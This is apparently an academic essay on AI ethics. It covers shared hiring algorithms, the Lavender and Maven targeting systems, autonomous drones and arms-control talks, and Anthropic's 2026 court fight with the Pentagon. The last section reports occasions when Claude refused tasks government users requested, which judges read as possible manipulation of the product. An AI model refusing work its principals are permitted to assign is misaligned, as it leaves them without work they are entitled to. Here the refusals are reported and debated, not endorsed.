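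Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single system wastes information. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had already shown in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm carries risks even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms choose between their own imperfect tools and a more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared tool whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their own. Independent tools make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm underrates may still be hired by the other. Many tools could be combined into a single better one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible in practice.

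The information argument also repairs part of Creel and Hellman's case. Sharing software may not leave more people without work, but it gives us less reason to think that the right people are without it. When one system rejects someone ten times, that person has had only one assessment, not the roughly ten that different systems would have given. If that assessment was mistaken, the other nine rejections would not reveal the mistake.

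### How often shared software rejects the same people

Until recently this debate had almost no data from real hiring, because a single employer cannot see what happened to its applicants elsewhere. The pymetrics records cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It keeps an applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them for other jobs. On average its models recommend 58 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 42 per cent as rejected, since a typical position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters cannot read them all.

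Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all four, and among those who applied for ten, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten. If each application independently had a 42 per cent chance of rejection, the figures would be roughly 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The study makes a more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rate of each position, and also finds more repeated rejection than chance would produce. If the same model had judged every application, about 42 per cent of people would have been rejected everywhere, far more than the measured rates.

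Shared software may not explain all of the excess. Some applicants are weaker than others, and employers that shared no software would also tend to reject them. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so they compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead real employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the effect is due to pymetrics.

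The way the system works provides better evidence. Employers who hire through pymetrics judge an applicant on the same stored game results for most of a year, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. An applicant rejected by one employer was therefore certain to be rejected by any other using the same model, though few applicants applied to two such employers.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models to simulate applying everywhere. Even the least successful applicant passed 52 models. Under a more realistic pattern of applications, however, people needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Applicants whom the software tends to misjudge have to search longer, and they cannot know that this is the reason. The figures come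 from one vendor with an unusual method, and the records end before employers began to use large language models widely, so other products may produce more or less shared rejection.

### Lazar's three questions about power

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, thinks a vendor's power would still need to be justified even if its software were accurate, treated groups equally and gave everyone a fair chance somewhere. His account of power also includes influence over what people believe and want. Power matters more when its effects are large, when it extends over much of a person's life, and when the same few people hold it over many others. A vendor may have little influence over any one applicant's career but a great deal over applicants as a whole.

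Lazar argues that such power faces objections even when its holder uses it well. It can interfere with people's freedom, it places some people above others who ought to be their equals, and it may take decisions about shared institutions away from those who live under them. Good results can outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. A full answer must meet three standards, which Lazar calls "what", "how" and "who": the power must serve a justified purpose, its holder must exercise it by proper procedures, and the holder must have the authority to do so. Legitimacy in the broad sense covers the "how" and "who" standards.

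Most of data ethics concerns what a system does and how it reaches decisions. COMPAS also raises the third question, which is who gets to decide. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind it could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once, just by preferring one understanding of fairness to another. Before such software existed, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts. Even if his choice were excellent, it would be fair to ask why he was entitled to make it.

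For hiring, the "how" standard would require at least that applicants can find out why software marked them down and can challenge the result. In *Mobley*, applicants had trouble finding out whether the software had judged them at all. The plaintiffs wanted to show people who joined the suit a list of all the employers using Workday's services, so they could identify the ones they had applied to. HR Dive reports that Workday objected that this would be unfair to its customers and could damage its competitive position. The judge acknowledged the risk to customers and ordered Workday to give an employer list to an administrator. In November Workday argued that nobody had shown its tools had assessed most of the applications. It may be right, but applicants would have difficulty proving otherwise.

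The "who" standard is harder to apply, because we don't usually think the unelected manager of a local shop needs public authority to choose her staff. Lazar answers that the demand for public authority grows with an institution's importance and reach, and is most stringent for "governing power", the power to set and enforce rules for other people. In his *Lecture I* (2024), on what he calls the algorithmic city, he argues that doing more good than harm is never enough to justify governing power.

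Whether a hiring vendor governs anyone depends on facts disputed in *Mobley*. If each employer chooses its own criteria, as Workday says, the power stays with thousands of separate employers and the vendor bears little responsibility. If most of them accept the settings they are given, the vendor is in effect writing rules for part of the labour market. Lazar does not say how many employers would have to do so for the vendor to count as governing, and it is hard to see how he could. His argument is convincing for a company that screens nearly everyone and unnecessary for one that screens hardly anyone, but it is unclear how it applies to the wide range of companies in between.

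### Is this already covered by competition and labour law?

One can reply that the law deals with these problems without a theory of legitimacy. Discrimination law may apply to the vendor as well as the employer, as Lin's ruling on agents shows. Competition law can act against a vendor that abuses a dominant position, and it already forbids employers to fix wages together. A vendor whose software rejects good candidates should also lose customers to a rival whose software finds them.

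The market part of this reply is the weakest. Employers buy the software and applicants bear its mistakes, so an employer that has filled its vacancies has little reason to worry about the people its vendor wrongly rejects. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, employers can all choose the shared tool for sensible reasons and still end up with worse staff.

The legal part is stronger, but Bommasani and colleagues describe gaps in it. Discrimination law protects people as members of particular groups, and someone whom software rejects everywhere because of how he plays a game may belong to none of them. American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the government in aggregate, so officials cannot see that many companies have turned down the same person. Measures of market concentration don't reveal this either, because one company's models may disagree with each other and models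 from rival companies may reject the same people. Enforcement is also uncertain, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, which leaves more of the enforcement to private suits like Mobley's.

Legislation could probably fill most of these gaps. Regulators could test each position separately and obtain vendors' records, and legislators could give researchers access to those records, as the European Union has done with the largest online platforms. Creel and Hellman would go further and forbid any one company's algorithms from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. So the objection is right that familiar kinds of law can solve much of the problem. But a legislature needs a reason to limit a vendor whose product is accurate and unbiased, and data ethics in the narrow sense does not provide one. Creel and Hellman's argument about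 exclusion might provide that reason, as might Lazar's argument about authority.

### The suppliers behind the vendors

Breaking up a dominant vendor would help less if its successors all used the same data. Good data are expensive, so rivals often use whatever is cheaply available. Creel and Hellman give the example of image recognition, where competing programs trained on one public collection of photographs made the same odd mistakes. They also cite medical software, which relies disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

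Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own products, are another shared component. Few organisations can afford to train one. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by several of the researchers who later studied pymetrics, proposed that systems with common components will produce more uniform outcomes, and named shared training data and shared foundation models as the two main cases. If this is right, two employers could choose competing vendors and still get much the same judgment of an applicant because both vendors had adapted the same model.

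It is hard to tell how concentrated the market for hiring software is. HireVue, one of the largest vendors, had more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies as customers according to a 2021 report that Creel and Hellman cite, and over 60 per cent in May 2023 according to Bommasani and colleagues. Eight of the ten largest US federal agencies also used it. Workday said in its November 2026 filing that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that count includes payroll and purchasing customers, so it doesn't show how many use the software to rank applicants. A customer may also use several products at once. Two companies built the three features in *Mobley*, which is modest evidence that hiring does not yet depend on a single vendor.

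Suppliers further up the supply chain have a different kind of power from a hiring vendor. A company that provides a foundation model, or the chips and data centres needed to run one, does not usually make decisions about individual applicants, but it can influence what every company below it can offer and on what terms. A bias audit would not measure this influence, because it counts decisions about applicants.

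Competition between suppliers gives only limited protection against this, as Lazar's example from the Covid-19 pandemic shows. Health authorities wanted phone apps to trace patients' contacts, and some wanted to combine the results with the work of human tracers. That required a central record of who had met whom, which reduced privacy. To work properly on almost any phone, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed together, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that ruled out the central record. Many people would say they chose well, but a government that weighed privacy and public health differently had no other supplier, because the two rivals offered the same design.

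## Machine-generated target lists and autonomous weapons

COMPAS and hiring software score people, and someone then treats those above a cut-off differently from those below it. According to Israeli intelligence officers, their army has used software in a similar way to decide whom to kill. Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, interviewed six officers who had served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that an AI system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, and that people did little to check the results.

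As Fortune (2024) summarised the officers' account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of militants they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them at one point. The army knew that the system was only about 90 per cent accurate. Even so, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The Conversation describes another program, called Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family. The officers also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

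The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the military's position that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. But Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is therefore about what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and any calculation from their figures depends on those figures being right.

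### How many wrong names?

The 10 per cent error rate seems to be the share of names on the list that were wrong, which would make 3,700 of the 37,000. The officers said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred marked names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. In the terms used for COMPAS, that is a positive predictive value of 0.9. If the sample contained 300 names, ordinary sampling error would put the number of wrong names between about 2,400 and 5,000.

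The number is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. It also depends on who counts as a militant. The data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, and an army that classes them as militants will record fewer errors than one that doesn't. The Broward County arrest records had a similar weakness. The 20-second check could catch the system's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man.

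Permitted civilian deaths may be a larger part of the harm than misidentified targets. In 100 strikes on junior militants, a 10 per cent error rate means that ten hit the wrong person. An allowance of 15 civilians per strike permits up to 1,500 other deaths. The actual number may be lower, but even a perfect classifier would not reduce the number permitted.

### Targeting in the Iran war of 2026

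The United States has since used AI on a larger scale. Its main system, Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. When the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven ran with Claude, a language model whose maker, Anthropic, had refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the two systems had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

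A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which shows how much checking there was to do. It isn't the time anyone spent on a target, because many officers worked in parallel and had prepared some of the strikes beforehand. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that about 20 people could now do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. The US command for the region told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that humans still fired the weapons. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September.

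In the same campaign, an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Money.bg's sources said it relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and that bright murals on its walls were visible from above. These preliminary findings don't establish that AI chose the school. But they suggest a fault that better software would not necessarily fix, because a program given outdated coordinates can process them correctly and still produce the wrong target.

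### Consent, appeal and equal error rates

Statistically, Lavender as the officers describe it is an ordinary classifier, with a score, a cut-off and two kinds of error. But the usual measures of a classifier can be very misleading in this case. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, nearly all of whom were not militants. If 3,700 non-militants were wrongly on the list, the false positive rate was about 0.17 per cent, less than a hundredth of the rate for white defendants in Broward County. An auditor who looked only at that figure would conclude that Lavender was exceptionally good.

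The moral standards of data ethics fit machine-generated target lists less well than its measures do. Nobody consents to an enemy army collecting their phone records, and armies have always spied on each other. A man whom the system has marked can't appeal, because he doesn't know he has been marked, and he can't correct a mistake after the bomb has fallen. He can't demand an explanation either, though the officer who approves the strike needs one.

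Equal error rates seem more promising, because it would be disturbing if a system misidentified one ethnic group more often than another, but they do not satisfy what each civilian is owed in war. Each has a claim against attack, whatever happens to anyone else. An army could equalise its errors between men and women by wrongly marking more women as targets.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

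The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three main rules that protect civilians under the law of war. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but they accept the core of these rules as customary law, which binds all states. The rules apply to both sides, whoever started the war.

Distinction means that armies may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. The protocol does not specify what percentage of doubt triggers this presumption. A 90 per cent accuracy rate is an average over the whole target list, so it is little help in resolving doubt about a particular man. Loomis made the same complaint about COMPAS, but a court could also look at the rest of his file, while officers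 using Lavender's list had only 20 seconds to check each name.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders have to judge this beforehand, with the information they have, so the result of an attack does not by itself show whether it was lawful. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so no error rate can determine whether the harm is excessive. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant is hard to reconcile with the rule, which requires a judgment about each attack. Accounts of 20-second reviews would make it difficult to believe the army if it replied that the number was only an upper limit and that officers still judged each strike.

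Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems are meant to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His point is about strategy, whereas the legal test of proportionality concerns the military advantage from an attack, not whether it helps to win the war. Still, a commander who measures success by the number of targets struck is misjudging that advantage, which the test weighs against civilian harm.

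Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose methods and times that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target proves to be wrong. The reported figures are most damaging on this principle. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, and spending ten times as long on each would take about 2,060 hours, roughly one officer's working year. An army can hardly claim that this was not feasible. Waiting until a man is at home with his family also appears to be the opposite of choosing a time that spares civilians, unless there was no other way to find him. In Minab, if the account of the old coordinates is correct, checking the target required only a look at a recent photograph.

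All three rules leave much to the attacker's judgment, and the attacker also holds most of the evidence. Military investigators, courts-martial and international courts can act afterwards, but only the attacking army can prevent a mistaken strike. People at risk from such a strike are in a weaker position than rejected job applicants, who can sue for the records.

### Sparrow's argument and its critics

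In all these cases a person formally approved the attack, but no one did on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays findings that Ukrainian officials and drone experts gave the New York Times. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and that it then selected its target itself, most likely propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other strikes contained small commercial computers but no antennas that a pilot could have used to steer. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but it fits earlier finds, including the V2U, a Russian drone with a similar computer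 that Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025.

Who is responsible for those three deaths? In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody would be responsible for deaths caused by weapons with enough autonomy, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong. His first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this even to our enemies, because otherwise we treat their deaths as if they did not matter. He then imagines a machine that learns from experience and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers three candidates for the blame.

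The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and they could not foresee what it would learn. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the machine, but if it really chooses its own targets, her orders do not determine whom it kills. It is unfair to blame her for something she could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and we cannot punish a thing that does not suffer. So nobody is responsible, and the first premise rules the weapon out.

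The argument depends on a machine that is independent enough that no person is to blame for what it does, but not enough of a person to be blamed itself. Sparrow compares using such a machine to using child soldiers, who also act on their own without being fully responsible.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who also wrote the Stanford entry, accept much of Sparrow's framework. But in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that the crucial issue is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than responsibility. They compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers can't eliminate the risk of collapse, so regulators decide how much risk is tolerable and engineers must meet that standard. Engineers who build carelessly are to blame for a collapse. If they meet a reasonable standard and the bridge falls anyway, it may be nobody's fault, and we don't conclude that building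 bridges is wrong. On this view, states have to set a tolerance level for autonomous weapons. Makers would be answerable for meeting it, and armies for using the weapons within it. A mistaken killing within the limit could then be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame, provided the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than the alternatives.

This answers Sparrow in principle, but the comparison with bridges is weaker than it looks. People who cross a bridge also benefit from it and can vote for the government that regulates it. Civilians in an enemy city have no say in the tolerance level and gain only if the army would otherwise have used something worse. Judging the weapon this way also requires knowing how often it fails in battle, which armies rarely publish.

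Later critics doubt that the responsibility gap exists. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), thinks that Sparrow's concept of the machine is incoherent. If the machine makes its own decisions, it is an agent and we should treat it as responsible. If it does not, its "decisions" are the combined decisions of the many people who designed and deployed it, as in any large organisation. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible takes several forms, and that we can still demand answers and reparation where blaming someone for a particular choice would be unfair.

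The Zaporizhzhia drone supports the critics. Whatever it recognised when it arrived, people had sent it towards a petrol station in a city and could no longer steer it. They took an obvious risk with civilians' lives, which is enough to hold them responsible. Sparrow's argument might apply to a machine that behaved in ways nobody had reason to expect, but a commander who knows a weapon is unpredictable can be blamed for using it. The serious difficulty in this case is practical, since Ukraine would have to identify the operators and take them into custody.

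### Could machines fight more lawfully?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin compares robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, and lists reasons to expect the robots to do better. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It may have better sensors, can combine information faster than a person, and could report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that checks every planned attack against the laws of war and blocks those that would break them.

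As evidence of how human soldiers behave, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. If a machine killed fewer civilians, refusing to use it on principle would lead to more civilian deaths, which would be difficult to justify to the victims' families.

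But his case holds only if the machine can make difficult judgments. The governor can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only if the machine recognises surrender, which may consist of a gesture or a dropped rifle. Proportionality is harder still, because somebody would have to put a number on the military advantage. Soldiers also sometimes refuse criminal orders, whereas a government that intends a massacre can leave the governor out, however well it is engineered. Even the absence of emotion may not help in the way Arkin expects. One Israeli officer, who like his colleagues had lost people in the Hamas attack, said that the machine had worked coldly and that this made it easier.

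Another objection would hold even if Arkin were right about the numbers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report and in later articles that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. In his view, nobody should be killed by a calculation that no human has considered, because a machine cannot understand what it is taking away. Many people share this reaction, but it is hard to turn into an argument that applies only to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that shells a position twenty kilometres away doesn't consider its victims individually either, and being killed by a soldier who hates you is not obviously more dignified. Amanda Sharkey, in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), concludes that opponents should not rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has so many meanings.

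The dignity objection is strongest, in my reading of the debate's own logic, where there was time to consider the person and nobody did.

That describes a 20-second review of a name on a list better than it describes a missile defence system with two seconds to react.

### Which arguments apply to which systems

Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia was an autonomous weapon. Only some of the arguments about one kind of system apply to the other, though both are often called "killer robots" in public debate.

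| Argument | Decision support | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precaution | Apply to the officer who approves each attack | Apply to whoever launches the weapon, who must judge in advance what it may attack |
| Responsibility gap | Weak, because a person approved the target | Stronger, but only if nobody could foresee the behaviour |
| Arkin's case for fewer war crimes | Applies in part, since people still decide and may be angry or afraid | Applies in full, if the machine can recognise civilians and surrender |
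| Dignity | Applies when the review is a formality | Applies generally, though also to some older weapons |

The difference between a machine-generated target list and an autonomous weapon depends largely on whether the person who approves each target really decides. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested something similar with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task. The study did not involve war, but officers who must approve hundreds of names have less time than its participants and more reason to trust the machine. If they approve everything, the difference between the two systems is mostly legal. It still matters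 for responsibility, because an officer who signs without looking has done something wrong that a court could identify.

### The negotiations after November 2026

Governments have negotiated about autonomous weapons but not about target lists, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed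 on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Nine states abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. No state can veto such a resolution, which puts pressure on governments but does not bind them.

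The convention's review conference met in Geneva three weeks later and ended on 21 November. Its members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the "watered-down mandate", as Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly, and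 to restrict the rest.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts are now to work out an instrument, not just its elements. But decisions still require consensus, so the states that voted no in October can block a binding treaty in 2028. The 163 states could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only those that joined, which probably wouldn't include the countries that make most of these weapons. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not restrict Lavender and Maven, as long as a person formally approves each target.

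### Has AI ethics neglected war?

Most of the AI ethics guidelines that Hagendorff examined left out military use, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. The complaint that AI ethics has ignored war is therefore fair as a criticism of guidelines, but philosophers were arguing about autonomous weapons years before most of those guidelines appeared. The campaign Stop Killer Robots has also demanded binding rules since 2013.

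The complaint is stronger when it concerns decision support. Much of the philosophical literature is about cases where no human chooses the target. According to the available accounts, humans in Gaza and Iran chose targets from lists that software had helped to make, and the urgent questions were how long they spent reviewing them and what information they could see. Data ethicists have useful experience with such questions. Someone who had studied COMPAS would want to know how the army drew its sample, whom it counted as a militant, and why it set the cut-off where it did. The answers could show that a system was carelessly designed, but even good answers to all these questions would not be enough to make a strike lawful.

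## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The United States used Claude when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, one day after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the model. The order gave the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, up to six months to replace it. The order arose from a contract dispute with Anthropic over who had the right to decide how the military used Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

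The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a mostly undisputed history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had more freedom than commercial customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms ruled out the two uses above. Anthropic could rely only on the contract, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude and cannot alter or switch off a model after delivery. Officials did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

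In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

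The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify that operation as Maduro's capture. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's abilities. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials had begun to doubt that they could depend on Claude.

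### An ultimatum and two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on the 27th, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in *Mobley*, who also heard Anthropic's case in California, thought the two threats contradicted each other. They are easier to reconcile than she allowed, since a military could reasonably worry about needing a supplier it does not trust. But compelling that supplier to keep working would be an odd response to a fear of sabotage.

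Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and banned it from the federal government. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close here". The company received formal notices of designation under two procurement laws the same day.

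Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under the two laws go to different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude during the same months.

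### Why the two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, by Mondaq's count. She rejected only the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Much of the difference between the rulings comes from how the two laws define a supply-chain risk.

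| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
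| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Lin read the older law as aimed at covert attacks. Congress had been concerned about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. A supplier that openly states what it will not allow is doing something different. The government's lawyers had also stopped defending their main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

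The majority in Washington held that the word "manipulate" was enough to bring Anthropic within the definition. Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, so the risk that the company would manipulate the product was, according to RedState, a "certainty". Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were "noble" but held them irrelevant. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Anthropic had argued that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that the whole definition concerned bad motives. The majority replied that "manipulate" doesn't always imply a bad motive.

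The history of the wording gives the majority some support, because Congress already had the narrower definition when it wrote the wider one and could have used "adversary" again. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading is also very broad, since nearly all companies that make language models train them to refuse certain requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. A supplier's main protection is then that the Secretary must also find that excluding it is necessary for national security and that milder measures are unavailable, though both findings are largely a matter of his own judgment.

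The courts also differed about the facts. The majority relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks that government users requested, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. The refusal Lin describes occurred at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. This is weak evidence about the military models, but the majority was partly concerned about future models, since a company that has trained refusals into one model can train them into the next. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test each version before deciding whether to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that a hidden restriction would go undetected.

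### Was it retaliation?

The wording of the two laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for their opinions. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

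Lin thought the evidence of motive was plain. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, which supports the majority's conclusion.

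Hegseth's ultimatum supports both readings. He offered to drop his threats if Anthropic accepted the clause, which suggests that the clause was what mattered to him. Signing it would not have reduced any risk of secret sabotage, and the government's lawyers told Lin that this risk existed whatever the contract said. The ultimatum therefore undermines the case for treating Anthropic as a saboteur, as the older law required. It weakens the government's case much less under the 2018 law as the majority read it, because an open refusal could itself be a risk under that reading. Lin also had more to judge, including Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, whereas the appeal concerned only the designation under the 2018 law.

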